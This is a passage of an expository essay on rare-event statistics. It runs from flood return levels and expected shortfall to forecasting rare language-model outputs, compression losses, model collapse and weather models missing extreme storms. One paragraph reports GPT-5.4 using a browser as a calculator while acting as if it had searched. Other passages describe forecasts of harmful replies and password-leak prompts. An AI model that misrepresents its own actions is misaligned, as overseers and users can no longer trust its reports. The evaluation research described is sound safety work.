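The four tails are similar at 1,000 days, where the engineer has plenty of data, but at 100,000 days the highest level is six times the lowest. She can't determine from her record which column to use. With k excesses, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. Her 27 years contain about 100 days above the threshold, so if she estimates ξ as 0.2, the standard error is 0.12. Values of 0 and 0.4 are both within two standard errors, and the 100,000-day return level is 9.9 if ξ is 0 and 40.1 if ξ is 0.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take almost 160 years of data.

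So an honest answer to her question is a very wide range. I would still prefer that to a single number from a distribution she picked for convenience, because she can at least see from the range how much a higher levee might matter.

Return levels are also easy to misread. A river that exceeds a level once in 274 years on average can do so at any time, and there is about a 10% chance that it will on at least one day in the next 30 years.

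### How the extrapolation fails

Even the wide range is too narrow if the assumptions behind it are wrong. One is that the process is stable. If the glacier above a river retreats, or rainfall increases, the old excesses come from a distribution that no longer applies. Statisticians can let σ or the share of days above the threshold change with time or temperature, but then they have to estimate the trend too and assume it will continue.

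Another assumption is that a single mechanism produces the extremes, or at least that the record includes all the important ones. Suppose rain produces the tail in the ξ = 0 column, and about once in 5,000 days an ice dam fails and raises the river above the threshold by an average of 5 instead of 1. A record of 1,000 days has an 82% chance of containing no ice dam failures. An engineer with such a record could fit the rain floods perfectly and still underestimate how often the river exceeds 9.9. It would do so about once in 17,000 days rather than the estimated once in 100,000, and most of those floods would come from ice dams. The Venezuelan storm of December 1999 was a real case of mixed mechanisms.

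The threshold also has to be high enough for the theorem to apply, and for some distributions that is very high. A Gaussian tail approaches its limit of ξ = 0 slowly. Days in its top 1% exceed the 1% threshold by 0.34 standard deviations on average. An exponential tail with that average excess puts the once-in-100,000-days level at 4.67 standard deviations, but the correct level is 4.26. A Gaussian quantity exceeds 4.67 only about once in 660,000 days, so the exponential extrapolation overstates the risk. If the true tail were heavier than exponential, the same extrapolation would understate it.

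Raising the threshold reduces this error but leaves less data. If the engineer used only the highest 0.1% of days in her 27-year record, she would have about ten values, and the standard error of ξ would be almost 0.4. A common compromise is to plot the average excess against the threshold and choose the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight. For a generalized Pareto tail, the plot is exactly straight.

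The formula for the standard error treats the excesses as independent, but high water often lasts for days, so 100 days above the threshold might come from only 30 floods. Engineers usually keep just the peak of each flood, which makes the data closer to independent but leaves fewer data points.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Financial firms apply the same mathematics to losses. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding. If the levels in the engineer's example were daily losses in millions of dollars, the 99% value at risk would be the threshold, $3 million, because losses would exceed it on 1% of days. Value at risk is a return level. The 99.9% value at risk, for example, is the loss that the portfolio exceeds on average once in 1,000 days, which the first row of the table gives.

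Value at risk carries no information about how bad the remaining days are. A portfolio that loses $3.1 million on its worst 1% of days can have the same 99% value at risk as one that loses $300 million on them. Expected shortfall covers those days, since it is the average loss when the loss exceeds value at risk. For a generalized Pareto tail with ξ below 1, and a value at risk v at or above the threshold, it is

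ES = v + [σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ)

In the example, the expected shortfall at the 99% level is $4 million if ξ is 0 and $4.7 million if ξ is 0.4. At the 99.9% level, it is $6.3 million and $11.0 million, respectively. If ξ is 1 or more, the expected shortfall is infinite, and the average of past losses tends to keep growing as the record gets longer.

Expected shortfall is the more informative measure, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on the sizes of the few largest losses. Banks use both measures to decide how much capital to hold.

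### Making a rare event common

Engineers can't collect another thousand years of river data, but researchers studying a computer model can run it as often as they like and change it so that a rare event happens more often. Weather researchers do something similar when they simulate unusually strong storms.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out the standard method, importance sampling. If an event is rare enough, direct sampling will almost certainly return an estimate of zero. The researchers instead draw their samples from an altered model in which the event is common. They give each sample x a weight

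w(x) = p(x)/p*(x)

where p(x) is its probability under the original model and p*(x) its probability under the altered one. Adding up the weights of the samples in which the event occurs, and dividing by the number of samples, gives an estimate of the original probability. For example, if the altered model produces an event 10,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001. If 100 out of 1,000 samples contain the event, the estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or one in 100,000. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 samples to see the event even once.

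Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared this method with direct sampling on several language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the event takes several forms and the altered model rarely produces some of them. Those forms then contribute nothing to most estimates, and nothing in the samples shows that they are missing. Reichherzer and colleagues saw signs of this in their study of flawed code. Reweighting was their most accurate method on short expressions, where the flaw takes only one form, but its estimates were sometimes far off on longer functions, where flaws take several forms.

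They extrapolate instead. They build a series of models in which the flaw becomes steadily more common, measure its rate where it is easy to observe, and extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the model they care about. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. In their opening example, a line through four points came within a factor of about 2.5, which they attribute only partly to luck. Like extrapolation from river records, the method relies on the line staying straight over a long distance, but here the researchers could check their estimates against direct counts.

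The probability of a rare event can also be estimated in stages. If one reply in ten is longer than some first length, one in ten of those is longer than a second length, and so on, then the probability of passing five stages is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, but researchers never have to estimate a probability below 10% at any single stage. At each stage, they generate new samples by making small changes to the ones that passed. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, with as few as 200 test runs. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution that they could define exactly, and they warn against reading the results as rates in everyday use.

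### Forecasting a language model's rarest outputs

Developers can test a language model on thousands of queries before release, but users then send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested whether extreme value theory can forecast rare behaviors at the larger scale from the smaller test. They could check every forecast because they could generate a large set of queries and withhold most of it from the forecasting method.

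A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate the probability of a specified reply without waiting for the model to produce it. For each of 19 topics, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries and calculated the probability p that each would produce one specified harmful reply. They then gave the forecaster 100 to 1,000 of the queries and used it to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the base versions of both.

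A straight line through the raw probabilities would eventually give values above 1, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They assume the tail is exponential on this scale (the ξ = 0 case), which means the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Between the two, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The method assumes that it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The highest p would then be about 0.006 among 10,000 queries and about 0.02 among 100,000.

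Much here depends on the assumption that ξ is 0. Extreme value theory also allows positive and negative values, and Jones and colleagues argue for zero mainly by analogy with the way a language model's prediction error falls with more training. The analogy makes zero a reasonable guess but doesn't prove it, though ten points would have been far too few to estimate ξ from the data.

The tail method's forecasts of the highest p were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The tail method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures for the tail method cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000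 reduced the average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The difference between the two methods was larger when Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would have a p above some fixed level that no test query had reached. With 1,000 test queries, the tail method was off by 0.76 orders of magnitude and the bell curve by 4.04. The bell curve did worse with 1,000 queries than with 100. Most of the extra queries are ordinary, and fitting them better can make the fit to the tail worse.

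They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one of many queries produces a rare event can be large even if the probability for each query is tiny. With 10,000 queries that each have a probability of 0.0001, it is 63%. Forecasts of this chance for up to 500,000 queries, based on 1,000 test queries, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for forecasts that used a bell curve.

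In other tests the errors were much smaller, partly because the probabilities were higher. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under many background instructions, and forecast the highest probability of a particular undesirable answer. The tail method's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The tail method had less of an advantage in the cases that matter most, where no test query had pushed the probability above one half. Its error there was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

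### Why the forecasts miss

Underestimates of the highest probability are the dangerous errors, and Jones and colleagues' method made them only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got a much worse result on real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic that users had sent to a chatbot, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tested.

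Their analysis of the method's error helps explain the difference. Part of the error is noise from having only a few high scores. With ten points, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, whatever the model. Another part comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. A third part appears when the test set lacks a rare, high-risk kind of prompt found in the larger set, and it always pushes the forecast down. If the larger set comes from a different distribution, a further error can be arbitrarily large. The last three errors correspond, respectively, to the engineer's problems of a threshold that is too low, a missing mechanism and an unstable process.

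Jones and colleagues generated all their queries on a topic from the same instructions, so their test sets probably missed few important kinds of query, and the upward bias from noise could dominate. Real users are more varied, so I would not count on the method to err on the safe side with them.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counted 20 kinds of misbehavior. They based their forecasts on these counts, without extrapolating to rarer events, and checked them against what happened after release. The paper reports that the median forecast across several models was off by a factor of 1.5, and that the method can't measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

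The largest forecasting error for the model GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for the behavior of using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the live product, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

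Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better on the kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where they beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. (Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before the release, but they improved the method and revised the forecasts afterwards, before looking at the outcomes.)

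### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Which of two methods does better can depend on how their errors are scored. Suppose an event has a true probability of one in a million, and one method estimates zero while another estimates one in 100,000. The second method's squared error is 81 times as large, although the estimate of zero is more dangerous for most safety decisions. Comparing logarithms instead penalizes an estimate of zero too heavily, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and a single such estimate makes a method's average error infinite.

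Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a proper scoring rule that avoids both problems. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Ignoring ε, the penalty for a tenfold error is the same in either direction when α is 1.5. When α is 2, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is almost five times that for a tenfold overestimate. An additional weight makes the same relative error count about equally for common and rare events.

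Parulekar and Liu applied the score to estimates of how often three small language models would choose a given next word, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Two methods based on importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest words. Their own method, which works in stages, was closest to the truth on average. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, this method scored best on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, an older method that tends to overestimate scored best.

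As with the trader in the previous section, the best forecast depends on how bad each kind of error is. No method found the true probability, and different proper scoring rules rank the wrong answers differently. The "true" values were also uncertain because they were estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times.

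### Training a model to have a more predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecasting method. The developer of a language model can do this, unlike someone forecasting floods, because the developer controls the system whose tail needs forecasting. During training, Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They extrapolate from the small set to the large one and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error.

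In the main experiment, a small language model had instructions to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of an unusually effective kind, so a test set of 44 usually had none and a set of 891 usually had at least one. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary training to keep the password secret.

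But the training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. The model has then practically stopped leaking the password, so an accurate forecast of its worst case matters much less. In a second experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid that sometimes contained traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training to perform well did.

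A version that changes the model as little as possible is a better test of whether training can straighten a tail. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 on passwords and 3.2 on the toxic prompts from real users. On the toxic prompts, the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets. For one of those sets, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude before training and within 0.3 orders of magnitude afterward.

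Accuracy can be a bad target on its own, because a model can become easier to forecast by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained with a fixed split of the prompts and no safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their usual method blocks adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk score. They tested the trained models only on kinds of prompt included in training, so a new kind could still produce scores far above the line.

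## Experiments on what training and compression do to rare cases

Ordinary training gives rare cases little influence because it adjusts a model's weights to reduce the average error over all past cases. Suppose one case in 10,000 is exceptional and the model's error on it is ten times the usual. Its squared error is 100 times the usual, but such cases are so rare that they add only about 1% to the mean squared error. If eliminating their error made the squared errors on ordinary cases 2% larger, the mean would rise, so training would adjust the weights in the opposite direction.

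Floods above the Swiss river network's 73 mm ceiling made up about one training day in 10,000. At that frequency, the network's typical error on these floods would have to be 100 times its usual error to make up half of the total squared error. Their actual share was probably smaller but not negligible. If the typical error on them was 40 times the usual, they added about 16% to the mean squared error, so their low frequency may not be the only reason for the ceiling. The same arithmetic applies to weather models trained on squared error.

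### Exceptions as description length

We can also treat a learned rule as a compressed copy of its data. Take a million yes-or-no outcomes, of which all but ten are "no". Writing them out one by one takes a million bits. The rule "always no" takes almost none, but anyone who wants to recover the data exactly also needs a list of the exceptions. There are about 2.8 × 10^53 ways to choose ten cases out of a million, so the list takes

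log₂(2.8 × 10^53) ≈ 178 bits

or about 18 bits per exception. A lossless code, which must reproduce every outcome, has to include those bits. A lossy code can leave them out, and it is then wrong in only 0.001% of cases.

Leaving out rare cases can be a sensible use of a model's limited space. Over a million cases, a pattern that saves one bit in 1% of them saves 10,000 bits, so a small model does better on average by storing the pattern and dropping the exceptions.

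The logarithmic score penalizes the same omission severely. When an outcome with stated probability p occurs, it adds a penalty of −log₂(p) bits. If a forecaster gives every case a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an exception, the penalty is 16.6 bits for each of the ten exceptions and almost nothing for each of the other cases. The total is about 181 bits, nearly the same as the list. The total rises to 299 bits if the forecaster says one in a billion, and it becomes infinite at the first exception if the forecaster says zero, even though the average Brier score is then an excellent 0.00001.

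Developers train language models on the logarithmic score, and the formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how common methods of choosing the next word cut off the least probable options when the model is in use, which sets their probability to zero. If the software keeps only the most probable words that together cover 95% of the probability, it can never produce a correct but rare answer in the remaining 5%.

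### Pruned image classifiers

Two lossy ways to compress a model are pruning, which removes some of its weights, and quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested which cases suffer from compression. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and looked for classes whose accuracy changed by more or less than the average. They also counted the test images whose most common predicted label differed between the 30 compressed networks and 30 uncompressed ones.

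| Network | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Stored in 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only 4 percentage points, but accuracy on 637 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Some classes gained, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

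The results for light compression are much weaker evidence. Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance level, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would reach significance by chance alone, and the counts of 58 and 68 are barely higher than that. Storing the weights in 16 bits changed the predicted label on 2,019 of the 50,000 images, while accuracy fell by 0.03 points. For many of these images, the model probably rated two labels almost equally likely, so any small disturbance would change its prediction.

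The affected images stood out more for their difficulty than for their rarity. Even the uncompressed network labelled only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine a sample. They judged the recorded label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Another 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images, so the experiment provides evidence about unusual pictures but little about rare classes.

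*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on text, with 9,840 training runs of two older kinds of language model. A text counted as affected only if its label changed, which partly explains why accuracy fell much further on the affected texts than overall. The affected texts tended to be longer and harder to read. They came from frequent and infrequent classes in roughly the usual proportions, except that the most frequent classes were underrepresented.

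### Rare facts in language models

Language models recall less about obscure subjects even before compression. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recalled 39% of the reference facts about popular entities and 24% of those about obscure ones. Its accuracy hardly differed, with 79% of its statements correct for popular entities and 76% for obscure ones.

Tests of what compression adds to this gap have given conflicting results. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) found that compression harms rare facts most. They quantized activations (the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next) to four bits, which leaves only 15 possible levels. The largest number sets the distance between levels, so a single outlier puts them so far apart that small numbers round to zero. In the worst-affected layers,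 93–98% of the numbers became zero. A standard remedy is to "rotate" the numbers first, which mixes them reversibly and spreads out the outliers. After a full rotation, only 19–22% became zero.

Developers usually judge such methods by perplexity, a form of the average logarithmic score on ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among eight equally likely words. With the best settings on four small models, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while the models answered 10–23% fewer trivia questions correctly from memory.

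Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured how rare a fact was by counting how many of the other three uncompressed models also answered the question correctly. Compression removed 43–51% of the correct answers that no other model gave. Of the correct answers that all the others gave, it removed 6–9% for three of the models and 19% for the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B. Differences in the models' confidence did not explain this gap. Among answers that the uncompressed models had given with similar confidence, compression still removed 38–56% of the rare ones and 9–12% of the common ones.

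Compressed or altered models with similar perplexity can lose very different numbers of facts. The uncompressed Llama-3.2-3B answered 777 questions correctly. With a cruder four-bit setting, it missed 227 of those questions, and with random noise of the same overall strength, it missed 506. Perplexity was 8.84 with the four-bit setting and 8.94 with the noise.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They applied 11 compression methods to three larger models and grouped the questions by how popular their subjects were. On the PopQA question set, the models usually kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones. One model, for example, lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38–40% of those about other subjects when 5% of its layers were removed. With four-bit quantization,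 the share kept in each group was within about 5 percentage points of the overall figure. The differences between groups were largest when pruning removed weights in a fixed pattern. On a second question set, the ordering of the groups was less consistent.

The results probably conflict because the tests define "rare" differently. A model can often guess an obscure politician's country or an obscure book's genre without having stored the fact, and compression may not impair its ability to guess. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's measure excludes most such questions, because if one model can guess an answer, the others often can too. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by applying both definitions to the same questions. The compression methods also differed, since Wu and colleagues quantized the weights but not the activations.

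Both studies found large losses that average scores did not show. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 22–35% of previously correct PopQA answers became wrong even at mild settings, where the usual scores hardly moved. The compressed models often remained fairly confident in the new wrong answers, typically giving them a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported milder effects from quantization, with a modest loss of factual recall that was larger in smaller models, and occasionally a gain. The 2019 finding therefore holds in that compression does uneven damage while average scores stay stable, but the rarest facts are not always lost first.

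A passage that a model has memorized word for word is close to a pure exception, because no general rule would reproduce it. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes pruning attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to each other. Pruning carefully chosen heads substantially reduced the number of training passages that the models could repeat verbatim. One of the models, GPT-2-XL, predicted the last word of a passage with 61.5% accuracy after pruning, compared with 61.3% before. Developers may welcome the loss of memorized passages that are private or under copyright.

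Distillation is another form of compression, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". To save storage, developers often keep only the teacher's most probable next words. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) points out that the student gets a poor training signal when the correct word is a rare one outside that list, and proposes keeping a random sample of the teacher's words instead. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that matching a teacher's main score is no evidence that a student has kept the teacher's rare behaviors. Wang cites a test in which distilled programming models differed from the teacher in up to 62% of cases, though these differences did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores.

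### Models trained on model output

Developers may train new models on published text and images that earlier models generated. Anything missing from one model's output is then also missing from the next model's data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the resulting decline "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, and argued that the tails of the data distribution disappear first.

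The simplest case is a model that copies the frequencies in its training data exactly. Suppose each generation trains on M examples produced by the previous one, and an outcome has a probability of 1/M. The data contain it once on average, but there is a 37% chance that they don't contain it at all. The model then gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. The chance that it has vanished is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. For an outcome ten times as common, the chance is only about 18% after ten generations. Without fresh data, a single outcome eventually replaces all the others.

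Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained the first generation further on Wikipedia text, and each later generation on the output of the one before it. Later generations produced more and more text to which the original model assigned high probability, and less of the rare text found in the real data. They also produced more false text that the original model would almost never have generated. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, average performance declined only slightly.

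Later work found that much depends on whether new output replaces the old data or joins it. In the simple frequency-copying model, every generation adds a random error to an outcome's estimated probability. If new output replaces the old data and the samples are large, the variance after 100 generations is almost 100 times that of the first error. If developers keep everything, the output of generation n is only 1/n of the pool, and its error adds only 1/n² as much variance. The total is then

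1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... < 1.65

times the variance of the first error, however many generations follow.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulation prevented collapse in experiments on language and image models, but that the final model could still be worse than one trained only on real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even in theory, accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions. Accumulation also can't supply an outcome missing from the original data; that requires new real data.

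Researchers also use "collapse" to mean different things. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, from any increase in average error to the disappearance of the tail alone. A model could lose its tail and still pass a test based on average error, for the reason given at the start of this section.

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) measured the loss of rare cases. They trained image generators on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with 128 pictures in each round. Bags made up 20% of the real pictures. They counted a run as a failure if, after six rounds of retraining, the most typical bags had fallen below half of their original share.

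When 6% of the pictures in each round were fresh real ones, 42% of runs failed. Raising the real share to 56% cut the failure rate to 9%, but adding random noise to the generated pictures before reusing them raised it to 35%. With noise, it took 88% real pictures to bring the rate down to 8%. The usual check would have missed the problem in the runs with noise and 56% real pictures, because a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags. However, the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share because distorted T-shirts were replacing them.

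Rarer classes did worse, so a share of real data that protects an average can be far too small for a rare class. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 settings without noise in which bags made up 1.25–12.5% of the pictures and 13–59% of the data were real. The failure rate exceeded 20% in 15 of them. These datasets were tiny, and at 1.25% a round of 128 pictures contains fewer than two bags. A developer with millions of pictures would have much less trouble with a class that rare, but could face the same problem with a class that has only two examples.

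In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that filtering generated data can speed up collapse when organizations such as hospitals cannot pool their records. If each organization keeps only the generated examples that resemble its own data, it discards cases that are rare locally but occur elsewhere. They also found that a reference built from several organizations' data, without sharing the raw records, reduced the loss of diversity.

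### Giving rare cases more weight

The most direct remedy is to make errors on rare cases count more in training. If the one-in-10,000 cases get a weight of 100, they contribute as much to the mean squared error as all the other cases together. Oversampling, which repeats each rare case 100 times in the training data, has the same effect on average.

Reweighting makes the model's probabilities wrong unless somebody corrects them. If an event has a true probability p and a weight of w in training, the forecast that scores best is

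wp/(wp + 1 − p)

If an event has a true probability of 1% and its training examples get a weight of 100, the model is trained to predict a probability of about 50%. Forecasters can divide the predicted odds by the weight to get back to 1%, but only if the model has learned the weighted probability accurately.

Extra weight also adds no information. If each of ten floods counts 100 times, the model still has only ten examples, and a large model can memorize their peculiarities instead of learning what causes floods. Weighting doesn't help with a kind of flood that has no examples. It also increases the influence of errors in the records. If one case in 1,000 is a real event and a clerk wrongly records one in 1,000 ordinary cases as an event, about half of the recorded events are false, and they get the extra weight too.

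In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy after making 20% of the training images atypical and shuffling the labels of another 20%. They compared two ways of adding variety by flipping and cropping images during training. One altered all the images, and the other soon switched to altering only the fifth that were hardest for the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the targeted method raised accuracy from 67.7% to 83.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 48.8%. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has far fewer pictures per class, so altering its ordinary pictures helps too.

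The targeted method also helped separate atypical images from mislabelled ones. The network's confidence in the recorded label rose during training for the atypical images but stayed low for the mislabelled ones. Developers could use that difference to decide which difficult cases to weight more heavily and which to relabel.

Rebalancing can improve accuracy on rare cases without reducing it on common ones. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) reports that correcting a teacher's bias toward common classes during distillation improved the student's accuracy both on rare classes and overall.

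Developers of forecasting models can give hard cases extra weight in the error measure. *EVEREST* (Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček, 2026) does this in a model that predicts solar flares. Its main error measure, the focal loss, multiplies the logarithmic penalty for each case by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave the correct answer. A case with p = 0.1 gets a multiplier of 0.81, and one with p = 0.9 gets 0.01, so the penalty for the harder case gets 81 times the weight. The researchers also fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest tenth of the model's raw scores, to make training emphasize the riskiest cases more.

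The model scored 0.966 on the True Skill Statistic for forecasts of strong flares up to 72 hours ahead. This statistic is the share of events with a correct alarm minus the share of non-events with a false one. The score is hard to attribute to the tail weighting, because removing an additional output that the model had learned from the same flare labels lowered it by 0.650, and replacing the method for combining information over time with a simple average lowered it by 0.427.

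The True Skill Statistic can also be close to its maximum of 1 when most alarms are false. A model that catches 97% of events and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods scores 0.96. If events occur in one period out of 1,000, the model will raise 97 correct alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 periods, so only about 9% of its alarms will be correct. An operator who can protect a satellite cheaply might accept that, but a town that had to evacuate each time would soon stop responding.

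## Experiments that hide the strongest storms from a weather model

Extra weight can't help with a storm stronger than any in the training data. To test how a weather model handles such storms, Sun and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) from its training data, trained it from scratch, and had it forecast cyclones of the kind they had removed.

The model was FourCastNet, a neural network from NVIDIA. It takes 20 weather variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours ahead. Feeding each result back in as the next input produces a forecast for several days. FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European weather centre, ECMWF, makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its center. Lower pressure means a stronger storm,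 and the average at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa).

The researchers made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. One left out every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which roughly removes storms of Category 3 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data, so a control set left out the same number of snapshots, chosen at random with the same mix of seasons, but kept all the strong storms.

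| Training set | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Control | A random 25%, none with a strong tropical storm | About the same as with the full set |
| No strong tropical storms | The 25% with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | About half of that 25% | Below 970 hPa for many storms there |
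| None in the North Atlantic | About a tenth of that 25% | Below 970 hPa for many storms there |

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each training set, starting from different random weights, because chance affects how any one network turns out. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four high-end processors. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018–2023 that the study classed as Category 5, meaning their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. For each storm, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

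### What the networks forecast

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day in September 2023. Its pressure in ERA5 fell to 960 hPa, according to a general-audience article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. The networks trained with strong storms forecast this rapid strengthening about a day late, and the pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all of their forecasts. The networks trained without strong storms forecast every time that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen very slowly. The pressure in these forecasts never fell below 980 hPa in five days, so they showed a moderate Category 3 storm.

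The results were similar across all 20 storms. When the forecasts started a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill on the first day, but the predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa. When the forecasts started a day after the storm had passed that level, these networks predicted that it would weaken, back towards the pressures in their training data. A few runs did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

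The usual scores gave no hint of this. The networks without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, the tracks of cyclones, and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. (A cyclone's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.)

If a forecaster had used the 255 runs for Lee as an ensemble, the estimated probability of a Category 5 storm would have been zero, because all five networks had the same gap in their training data.

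Missing physics is a possible explanation, but Sun and colleagues found evidence against it. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the inward pull of the low pressure in a cyclone roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's center, V is the wind speed, g is gravity, and f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the center. The networks trained on the full data violated it about as badly but still forecast the strengthening, so building the equation into training might make the storms more realistic without improving forecasts of intensities absent from the training data.

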